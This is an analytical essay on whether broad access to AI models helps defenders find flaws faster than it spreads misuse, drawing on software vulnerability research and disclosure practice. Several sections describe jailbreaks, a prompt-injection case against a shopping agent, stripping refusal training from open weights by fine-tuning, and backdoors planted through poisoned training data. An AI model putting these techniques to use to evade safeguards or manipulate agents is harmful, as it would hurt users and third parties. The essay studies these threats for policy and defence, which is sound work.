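# Does broad public access to AI models find flaws faster than it spreads misuse?

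## What is the many-eyes argument for AI?

The many-eyes argument is that a technology becomes safer when many people can use and inspect it, because they find more of its faults than its makers would alone, and somebody then fixes them. Programmers first made this argument for open-source software, whose source code (the human-readable text of a program) anyone may read, change and share. Researchers and companies that favour openly available AI models now make the same argument for AI. Critics reply that people who want to misuse a model benefit from the same access, and that a fault in the numbers a model learns in training is harder to find and fix than a fault in a line of code.

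### Raymond's claim about software

The programmer Eric Raymond presented *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* at a Linux conference in May 1997 and published it as a book in 1999. His example was Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds was building in public with volunteers, sometimes releasing more than one new version a day. Raymond stated the many-eyes argument most carefully in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, where he wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". The famous short version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's Law.

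The argument depends on the variety of users as much as on their number. Each user runs the program in a different way and with different tools, so one more user might hit a fault that everyone before had missed. The work divides well because testers need to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly at all to one another. In a later edition of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (2002) explained the argument more exactly. One error can produce several symptoms, and there can be several ways to trace them back to the cause, some far easier than others. A single expert who tries these one by one may well start with a hard one. If many people each pick one, somebody will probably start with the easiest, and the others can stop once that person has the fix.

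Torvalds corrected Raymond on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. For AI models, understanding and fixing a problem may be harder than finding it, and much of the dispute about openness depends on whether it is.

Linus's Law depends on readable code. Raymond observed that users who cannot see the source report only surface symptoms, leave out background the developer needs, and seldom explain how to reproduce the bug reliably. A tester who can read the code can point to the line at fault. The law also depends on willing reviewers. Contributors to Linux chose to take part and were interested enough to learn how the program worked and attempt a repair. It also depends on patches that are easy to distribute, so that a fix goes out in the next release and reaches everyone soon after.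 A commentator writing for Microsoft added another condition, that the constant changes do not create new problems faster than people solve the old ones.

Raymond's account of debugging doesn't consider adversaries. When a bug crashes a program, everyone involved wants it fixed. But a bug that lets an intruder in is useful to the intruder until it is fixed, so it matters who finds it first and who learns about it next.

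### The argument carried over to AI

Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* states that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". More than 1,800 people signed it, including Yann LeCun of Meta and the security specialist Bruce Schneier. They granted that malicious actors can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but held that the same is true of proprietary technology. They also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so the statement supports openness in general, but not the release of any particular model. *Mozilla Foundation on Trustworthy AI*, a guide from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, is closer to Raymond's argument. It lists quick detection and resolution of bugs and vulnerabilities among the benefits of openness,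 and cites the security record of open-source software as the precedent.

In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also argued that a world with widely deployed AI is better because "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors", as Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world* reported. This argument is about resources, so it could hold even if outsiders never found a flaw in Meta's models, and evidence about flaw-finding does little to settle it. In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, objected that openness works well for operating systems but that nobody can scrutinise AI models in the same way.

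Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early statement of the doubts in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and for most AI development up to then, but they worried about the offence-defence balance for more capable future models, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defend. They argued that in software, attackers could probably have found the flaw anyway, and the patch is fairly easy to write and goes out through automatic updates. They argued that repairs to a model take more research, often work only in part, and may never reach people running older copies. They called their conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model, its use and the parts its developer releases.

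They also thought outside help was most valuable for complex safety problems, such as abilities that surface months after release, and less valuable for self-contained bugs, which a company can often fix cheaply in-house. This view accepts much of the many-eyes argument, but it means that extra eyes help most with the problems that are hardest to fix.

Incentives also differ, because a software patch protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often takes away something the user could do before. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examined what users of open models want by analysing 134 posts from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members valued reliability, privacy and the chance to experiment, and they were willing to build datasets and evaluation tools that others could use. But some also chose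 open models to get around what they saw as censorship, and these members regard a model's refusals as flaws to fix.

### What a tester can see

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, which can monitor, change or withdraw it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Many people call such models open-source, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, and that nobody can recall the weights after publication.

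The difference matters for safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filters, account checks and monitoring. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A false positive occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. The company that hosts a model can keep all of these safeguards running. With an open-weight model, only the refusal training is part of the weights, and a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples.

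Access therefore comes in degrees.

| Access | What a tester can do | What a tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chat website or app | Type requests and read replies | Answers that have already passed through the safeguards |
| Programming interface (API) | Send many requests automatically and repeat them | Answers, and on some services the probability the model gave each word |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's interface | Train a version of the model on chosen examples | How behaviour shifts with training, while the developer can inspect the examples |
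| Downloaded weights | Run the model without outside filters and change any part of it | The internal calculations behind each answer, but not the training data unless the developer publishes it |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access in a similar way. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or the ability to fine-tune, and white-box access gives full access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations are still black-box, which limits what they can establish. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests, so a clean result depends heavily on how skilfully they asked. A tester on the public service may also be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability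 or a safeguard is hiding it.

Developers sometimes give selected testers more access, such as a version without refusal training or with the classifiers switched off. These testers do red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. But there are few of them, and they are often short of time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had no more than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

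The many-eyes argument tends to treat the number of testers and how much of the system they can inspect as the same thing. Millions of people can use a hosted model without seeing its internals, much like Raymond's users without source code, while only a handful can inspect more of it. Releasing the weights gives that deeper access to everyone with the skill and computing power to use it, including attackers.

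### Five kinds of flaw

A flaw is any reproducible behaviour of an AI system that its developer or the public has good reason to want corrected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws more formally as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It distinguishes them from incidents, which are events where harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened. Flaws vary widely, and having more people look for them helps with some kinds more than others.

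Safeguard bypasses get the most attention. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests at once. Testers measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output. The victims are usually third parties who never used the model, and the person who found the jailbreak may want to keep using it.

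Prompt injection works against the user. Someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who plants text on a product page so that an AI shopping agent buys a more expensive item. Users have good reason to want this fixed, as they do with ordinary security bugs in the product around the model, such as a faulty login or a leak of other people's data. Those bugs are in normal code, so Raymond's reasoning applies to them with little change.

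A model can behave badly in normal use, without an attacker. It may give biased answers or treat a harmless question as dangerous. The many-eyes argument is strongest for these flaws, because people with different languages, jobs and problems will put a model into situations its developer never thought to test. Their reports may still be poor, since they can see only the symptom.

Hidden backdoors are the worst case for the many-eyes argument. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Zingg and colleagues note that a few poisoned documents in the training data are often enough to create one, and that theoretical work has produced backdoors that even a tester with full access to the weights could not detect. Ordinary users are unlikely to type the trigger by accident, so a billion uneventful conversations would be weak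 evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### What happens after a find

After someone finds a flaw in an AI model, the developer may receive a report, fix the flaw and roll out the fix to users. People may also share and copy the exploit, leading to harm. A single post on a public forum can start both processes, because the developer's staff and people who want the exploit can read it at the same time.

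Software security has developed customs for fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. According to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), some finders used to deal privately with the vendor (direct disclosure), while others published at once, sometimes without warning anybody (full disclosure). The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first, often through an intermediary, and publishes after an agreed time for a fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, gives the common period as 90 days. Many companies also run a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reported flaws.

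For AI, the repair process often stalls at the reporting stage. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, and found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often keep two or three separate addresses for different kinds of problem. Longpre and colleagues write that this confusion contributes to a culture in which people post many jailbreaks on social media. If a flaw affects several companies' models, the finder has to notify each company separately, while someone copying a jailbreak doesn't have to do any of this work.

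The chains also end differently for hosted and open-weight models. When a company changes a hosted model on its servers, every user gets the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using old copies.

Publishing a flaw also has benefits, though. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that the vulnerability lies in the system's flaw, not in the specific attack somebody found, and that publishing it with some insight into the cause promotes better design. The value of secrecy depends on rediscovery, which is when someone independently finds a flaw that others already know about. Keeping a flaw quiet for 90 days protects few people if attackers would have found it within a week anyway, but publishing it early helps attackers who would otherwise have needed years to find it.

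The basic measurement therefore compares fix time, which runs from a report to a correction that is in force for users, with the time from the first sharing of a flaw to its first harmful use. *SoK* uses public records to take similar measurements for software, timing the steps from report to fix and from disclosure to the first exploit and attack. It also cites earlier research showing how misleading a single date can be. Attacks on undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. In a sample of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

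For AI, then, testers would need more than the date a company announces a fix. They would have to measure the attack success rate before and after the fix, on both the original attack and variations of it. They would also have to count false positives, because a classifier that blocked every request would otherwise score perfectly. They would need to know how many of the outsiders' finds were new to the developer, how often other people rediscovered them, and how many people copied an exploit while it still worked. Measuring harm would also require a baseline, because what counts is the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

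The data would favour the many-eyes argument if outsiders reported serious flaws that the developer had missed, and if lasting fixes were in place before many people had copied the exploits. If most reports repeated what the developer already knew, or if jailbreaks kept working and spreading long after someone had reported them, public access would be helping attackers more than defenders.

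## What did software security learn from many eyes?

Programmers have kept public records of security bugs for decades, so researchers can test the many-eyes argument far more thoroughly on ordinary software than on AI. Most of this research concerns vulnerabilities, the bugs that let an outsider break into a computer or misuse it. Years of scrutiny made some carefully maintained programs safer, but progress was slow, and attacks on a flaw often multiplied once it became public.

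### Do vulnerabilities run out?

Fixing a vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer only if the program doesn't have too many others. If users find 25 of a program's 50 vulnerabilities and those are fixed, attackers have half as many left to look for, but if the program has thousands, fixing 25 hardly hinders them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2004) tried to work out which case was closer to reality.

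He reasoned that if a program has a limited supply of vulnerabilities, people should find fewer new ones as it ages. His data came from ICAT, a US government index of known vulnerabilities, and he used the release date of the earliest affected version to estimate when each one had entered the code. For three of the four operating systems he studied (Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), the discovery rate fell, but never by a statistically significant amount, and for Windows NT 4.0 it didn't fall at all. He also sorted vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, and only the 1999 group had a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, a method he warned would exaggerate any decline, the discovery rate still took about two and a half years to halve.

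Rescorla concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, and suggested moving some effort from finding vulnerabilities to user education and better responses to attacks. His result didn't show that scrutiny is ineffective. His samples were small, with only 39 vulnerabilities for FreeBSD, and the index often recorded affected versions poorly. He called for better data.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter collected better data for one system, OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long put security first. They went through its version history by hand to date when each vulnerability entered and left the code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 62% were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A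 statistical model fitted to the reports put the expected rate at about one every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end.

The supply of vulnerabilities did shrink, but slowly. Half of the older vulnerabilities that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years after that first version came out, and under the model, about a third of the original vulnerabilities were still undiscovered. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline might reflect fading interest. OpenBSD's developers were also unusually careful, so a typical project could well do worse.

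In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both became more secure with time, but today's developers didn't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. This suggests the improvement came largely from cleaning up old code. OpenBSD had plenty of it, since at least 61% of the lines in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in seven and a half years.

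### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The value of secrecy depends on rediscovery, and Rescorla turned that trade-off into a formula. Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability that nobody else knows about. If she tells the vendor, it publishes a fix, and attackers who read the announcement go after machines whose owners haven't updated. Call the cost of those attacks C<sub>pub</sub>. If she keeps quiet, there is some probability *p* that attackers find the vulnerability themselves. They then exploit it in secret for a while, at a cost of C<sub>priv</sub>, and the public round of attacks follows anyway once somebody notices. Telling the vendor reduces the expected damage only if

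*p* × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

Rescorla had to infer *p* from how quickly vulnerabilities ran out, but later researchers counted second finds directly.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined how often Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one finder. Two larger studies followed. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research institute RAND, used rare data from a private group that developed exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning ones with no public fix. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) searched the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL for vulnerabilities that two different parties had reported.

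| Study | Vulnerabilities | What counted as a second find | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | Microsoft credited more than one finder | Just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 exploits from one group, 2002–2016 | Somebody else found the vulnerability and made it public | 5.7% after one year |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 from four products | A different party reported the same vulnerability | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

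The two 2017 estimates differ partly because they are based on different kinds of vulnerabilities. The group in the RAND study kept vulnerabilities that it could turn into working exploits and that nobody had yet made public. These were probably harder to find than the average bug in a browser's records, and bugs that are easy to find tend to be reported several times.

The two teams also counted different events. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out, the RAND study measured how often vulnerabilities became public. Its data would not include a rediscovery that a foreign intelligence agency kept secret. Herr and colleagues counted reports sent to vendors, but attackers rarely send them. Neither team could observe how often attackers rediscover a flaw, which is the number used in Rescorla's formula.

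The rate also depends heavily on the time window, as Ablon stressed in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint Black Hat talk by both teams. CyberScoop reported that the rate in the RAND data was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. At the one-year rate of 5.7%, Rescorla's formula favours disclosure only if the secret attacks would do more than 16 times as much damage as the public ones. At the 14-year rate, the threshold falls to 1.5 times. The same data can therefore support secrecy or disclosure, depending on the time window used.

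Rediscoveries also cluster in time, which an average doesn't show. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of second reports came within a month of the first. Researchers may be using the same new tools or following the same news, so the first find could mean that others are close behind. RAND's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a vulnerability that indicated how long it would last, so it is hard for a finder to know which ones are safe to keep quiet about.

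### What happens after disclosure

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used security data from 11 million computers to measure how attacks change when a vulnerability becomes public. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that the pair identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had been using for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

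This is strong evidence that disclosure spreads exploits, but it doesn't settle whether disclosure does more harm than good. Secret attacks tend to hit chosen, valuable targets, so one of them may do more damage than thousands of automated attempts against ordinary machines. The victims of a secret attack also have no patch to install and often no idea that they need one. And the evidence covers only 18 vulnerabilities, all already known to attackers, so we can learn little from it about a flaw that only its finder knows.

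Much of the increase depends on ready-made tools. Rescorla cited earlier work that found intrusions stay fairly low while attackers have only a description of a vulnerability, and rise dramatically when somebody releases a program that exploits it. Such programs can appear quickly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2020 study of 75,807 vulnerabilities, 3,164 of which had public exploit code. The median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 because some exploits came much later. They also cite Google's threat analysts, who tracked 138 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 that attackers exploited before or after disclosure. The average time to exploit was five days.

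Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Java logging library Log4j, is the best-known case of attackers outpacing maintainers who responded quickly. A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported it privately on 24 November 2021. Details of how to exploit it became public on 9 December, and Log4j's volunteer maintainers had an official fix out by the next day. Attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable servers within hours of the details appearing, and security companies later traced the first attempts to the start of December. The first fix was incomplete, so the maintainers had to publish further versions that month. This was an excellent response by the standards of most software, but Log4j was included in thousands of other products, and many organisations didn't know they were running it.

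### Fast fixes, slow warnings

Open-source maintainers now usually fix a vulnerability before they announce it. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with patches that could be retrieved from the code-sharing site GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the maintainers had written the fix before the entry appeared. The median gap between fix and entry was 18 days and the mean was 147. These figures may make open-source projects look somewhat better than they are, because the sample leaves out every vulnerability without a linked patch.

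The gap also creates a risk specific to open development. When maintainers change public code, anyone watching the project can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong, while most users don't know they need to update. Tran and colleagues built an AI system to do this. Its best version used the patch and the program's code, without a vulnerability report, to produce working demonstration exploits for 85.3% of a set of JavaScript vulnerabilities. The average cost per vulnerability was no more than 25 cents with any version. Attackers can use such a system, as can defenders who want to check whether they are exposed.

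Users of open-source software sometimes learn of a vulnerability long after it has been fixed. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,951 vulnerabilities that had left some trace on GitHub before disclosure. For 15.4% of them, more than a year passed between the first trace and the public notice. A closer review of 94 of these slow cases found a median of 9 days to patch and 619 days to disclose. The most common causes of delay were late reports to the US national vulnerability database, misjudgements of how serious or relevant the problem was, and projects that nobody was actively maintaining.

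Even a well-known fix can take months to reach people's devices. Android phones run a modified version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a Linux fix has to pass through several intermediate versions before a phone maker ships it. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave AI agents public Linux fixes and asked them to build attacks that would give an ordinary Android app full control of the phone. Of 152 candidate vulnerabilities, the agents triggered 38 from an ordinary app and produced working exploits for 17. The successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours and $321 of computing. The corresponding fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones.

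The contrast is slightly less stark than it looks, because the 14.3 hours excludes failed attempts and the 181 days comes from only eight pairings of a vulnerability with a phone model. But an attacker needs only one successful attempt. At release, 64.1% of the Pixel software versions in the study contained at least one of the 17 vulnerabilities that was already public. Only three of the 17 appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study, so the people responsible for updates may not have realised that the others mattered.

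Across software as a whole, it is hard to tell how often attackers exploit a flaw before it is fixed, because most of the necessary dates are missing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered public records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found disclosure dates for 98% of them but patch dates for only 15.7%. They found no dates for when the vendors were first told, so the time from first report to fix cannot be calculated for any of them.

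The available exploitation dates need care because most record when a catalogue listed a vulnerability, which can be years after the first attack. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, 40% of the exploitation dates came from a source that actually recorded when someone had published exploit code. After making corrections and setting aside dates they could not put in order, they were left with 59 vulnerabilities whose first recorded patch came after the first evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. They caution that this gap mostly measures the time from a catalogue listing to a software distributor's fix. If decades of shared databases still don't let researchers reliably measure whether patches come before attacks, claims about whether finding flaws outpaces misuse in AI also deserve caution.

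### When many eyes helped

Open code helped when somebody read it. The OpenSSL library protects a large share of the world's internet traffic, and anyone could inspect its code, but very few people worked on it. In 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Herr and colleagues note that the two discoveries came within days of each other. The bug had been in the public code for more than two years. An enormous number of people could have looked at the code during that time, but users evidently could infer very little from this about how many were looking.

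After Heartbleed, technology companies paid for more work on OpenSSL. By the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled, and the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities while making its code simpler. The count of known vulnerabilities made OpenSSL look worse even as this work improved it. A short list of known flaws can mean either that a system is sound or that nobody has searched it properly.

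The benefits of scrutiny also take time to accumulate. OpenBSD's developers and users spent years removing bugs from code that mostly stayed the same, so each fix remained useful in later versions. New code brings new bugs, so review has less lasting benefit when a project frequently rewrites its code.

A larger crowd doesn't speed up repairs by itself. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) used public code histories to measure how long projects took to deal with known vulnerabilities. The median was 34 days overall, but 68 days in projects with more than 1,000 contributors and 24 to 28 days in smaller ones. Projects with 5 to 50 core developers were the quickest, at 20 days, while those with fewer than five took 29 and those with more than 50 took 61. These weak correlations don't prove that extra contributors slow a project down. Very large projects often bundle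 other people's software and have more places to change, which may lengthen their times because the study counted up to the last change that mentioned the vulnerability. Still, the results fit Torvalds's remark that finding a problem and fixing it are usually jobs for different people. A crowd can find flaws, but fixing them depends on a team with the time and authority to change the code. Projects with steady activity had a median of 25 days, against 64 for less active ones.

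Finally, users have to receive the fix. In Rescorla's formula, disclosure looks bad mainly because so many machines stay vulnerable after a patch comes out, and he noted that automatic updates would reduce that harm. Users of a browser that updates itself within days can therefore benefit from a public report that would put the owners of a rarely updated phone at risk for months.

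## When does wider access help, in theory?

In many of the software cases, the outcome depended on how long users waited for a fix after attackers learned of the flaw. A simple mathematical model can show how that wait interacts with the number of people who have access. It is an original illustration with made-up numbers, not a published result, so it can show which conditions matter but not how often real AI systems meet them.

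### A race to find one flaw

Suppose an AI system has one undiscovered flaw and three groups of people might find it. Well-meaning people, who report privately to the developer, find it at a rate of *ka* per week, where *k* is the breadth of access. Casual ill-meaning users find it at a rate of *kc*. Determined attackers find it at a rate of *d* regardless of the breadth of access, because they will buy, steal or trick their way in if they have to. After a private report, the developer needs *F* weeks to deploy a fix to users. For simplicity, the chance that someone finds the flaw in any given week doesn't depend on how long it has gone unnoticed.

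The developer wins the race if the fix is in force before anybody ill-meaning finds the flaw. The chance of that is

[*ka* / (*ka* + *kc* + *d*)] × exp(−*F* × (*kc* + *d*))

The first part is the chance that a well-meaning person finds the flaw first, and the second is the chance that no ill-meaning person finds it during the *F* weeks of repair.

Let *a* = 0.1, *c* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.1. At *k* = 1, well-meaning finders and determined attackers would each take ten weeks on average to find the flaw, and casual ill-meaning users would take 50. In the last column of the table, half of the well-meaning finders post the flaw openly instead of reporting it. Attackers can read an open post, so it counts as an ill-meaning find, which lowers *a* to 0.05 and raises *c* to 0.07.

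| Breadth of access (*k*) | Fix takes 1 week | Fix takes 4 weeks | Fix takes 1 week, half post openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Widening access from 1 to 10 raises the developer's chance from 0.40 to 0.57 if the fix takes a week, but lowers it from 0.28 to 0.23 if the fix takes four. The two levels of access give the same chance when the fix takes about 2.9 weeks. In every column, widening access helps up to a point and then hurts. The best breadth is about 6 with a one-week fix and just under 3 with a four-week fix.

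Wider access helps only by letting well-meaning people find flaws before determined attackers do. If there were no determined attackers, it would speed up the other two groups equally, so a well-meaning person would be no more likely to find a flaw first, and the repair period would be more dangerous. The case for wide access is therefore strongest when determined attackers are already looking for flaws and restrictions don't slow them down.

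How people report a flaw matters more than how many people have access. If half of the finders post openly, widening access from *k* = 1 to *k* = 10 makes the outcome worse even when a fix takes one week, because the break-even fix time drops from 2.9 weeks to about six days. At *k* = 10, open posting cuts the chance from 0.57 to 0.17.

The developer's own testers also make outside finders less useful. Suppose the testers would find the flaw at a rate of 0.1 a week, regardless of the level of access. With a one-week fix and private reporting, widening access from 1 to 10 would then raise the chance only from 0.55 to 0.58. Outside finders add most when they find flaws the developer would have missed.

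### The case where openness makes no difference

If there are no determined attackers and fixes are instant, *k* cancels out of the formula and access makes no difference. Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes a related theorem he proved in 2002 for systems with many bugs. He started from the standard result that the failure rate of software falls roughly in proportion to the time spent testing it. Suppose closing a system makes every bug five times harder to find. Attackers then need five times as long to find a given bug, but testers have also removed fewer bugs, and the two effects cancel.

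The theorem requires that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it turns up. Anderson didn't think real systems met these conditions. He offered the theorem as a way to find out which departures from the ideal matter. One such departure is slow repair. He cited a study that found IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time users reported them.

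Bugs can also be correlated, so finding one can show other people where to look for more. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The race model leaves this effect out because it treats each flaw separately.

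### What the race leaves out

The model includes wins and losses but not the size of the harm. With a one-week fix, widening access from 1 to 10 reduces the chance of losing the race from 0.60 to 0.43. Expected harm would still rise if each loss became more than 1.4 times as harmful, which could happen if many casual users copied an exploit that only a single attacker would have used before. On the other hand, many flaws found by people with bad intentions add no harm, because the person loses interest or could have got the same help elsewhere.

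Fixes can also fail. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows when repeated finding and fixing is enough to protect an AI system. The defender eventually blocks every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, testers always have some chance of finding each remaining one, every repair works, and later updates don't undo earlier repairs. Repairs that work only some of the time delay this result but don't prevent it, as long as failed attempts leave earlier protection in place.

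In their analysis, the time needed to block every attack also depends on how much each repair covers. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in ten equal families, and testers find one attack at random each round. If each repair blocks only the reported attack, their formula gives an average of about 7,500 rounds to block everything. If each repair blocks the whole family, the average is about 29. No realistic increase in the number of testers would make up that difference, so whether a fix for one jailbreak also stops its variations matters more than how many people are testing.

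New features can make new attacks possible while the defender is still blocking the old ones. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender may then eventually block each attack even though some attack works at every moment.

The race model also holds the fix time constant as access widens, although more finders send more reports to the same staff. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, modelled repair as a queue. Once valid reports arrive faster than staff can deal with them, the backlog keeps growing, and overloaded staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones. In simulations with discovery at eight times the normal rate, doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 vulnerabilities per system, compared with 0.88 when the organisation kept the same capacity and only weakened the links between its systems. In the race model, if a tenfold widening of access stretched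 the fix time from one week to four, the developer's chance would fall from 0.40 to 0.23.

Finally, attackers respond to incentives. In a second model, Majumdar and Chavan let the attacker decide how hard to search after seeing the defences. The attacker gives up if the defender's discovery rate times its repair rate is high enough, given the exploit's value and the cost of searching. Quick repair helps even when an attacker finds the flaw first, because the exploit is useful for less time. The race model treats every such case as a complete loss, so it undervalues fast repair.

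### How long should finders wait before publishing?

The race model also treats the fix time as given, although the developer partly chooses it. Testing and distributing a fix costs money, so a developer may delay it, especially if other people bear most of the losses from attacks. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a body acting in the public interest that sets a protected period before it publishes a vulnerability, and a developer that knows this deadline and decides when to release a patch.

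The best disclosure deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make the vendor hurry. Immediate publication exposes users before a patch can be ready, and permanent secrecy removes much of the pressure to write one. In the race model, the deadline helps by shortening *F*.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a disclosure deadline to protect users. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before attackers find it independently, and attackers must need longer to work out an exploit from the patch than users need to update. AI tools make all three harder to meet. Setting a deadline also assumes that a good patch is possible. If a developer doesn't know how to repair a model's behaviour, a deadline could force it to withdraw a feature or announce a weak fix, and publishing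 the flaw would then mostly help attackers.

### Who can use what gets published?

Publishing a flaw or a research result helps only people who don't already have it and can use it. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 text generator, and critics of the delay borrowed many of their arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether those arguments apply to AI research and set out the factors that decide whether publishing it helps attackers or defenders more.

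| Factor | Publication favours attackers when | Publication favours defenders when |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the knowledge anyway | Attackers couldn't have found it alone, but defenders could | Attackers already have it and defenders don't |
| Ability to apply it | It comes ready to use, or takes little skill | Using it for harm takes expertise or money that attackers lack |
| People looking for a solution | Few new people start work on one | Many new people start work on one |
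| Availability of a solution | The weakness is basic to how the system works | A fairly small change removes it |
| Spreading the solution | Many people must each change their habits or equipment | One organisation can make the change for everybody |

The first two factors interact. Experts may not need a publication and beginners may not be able to use it, so it makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Its position depends on what researchers release. A paper helps people who can write their own code, code helps those who can't, and trained weights help people who couldn't afford to train a model. A finished exploit widens the zone to include almost anyone.

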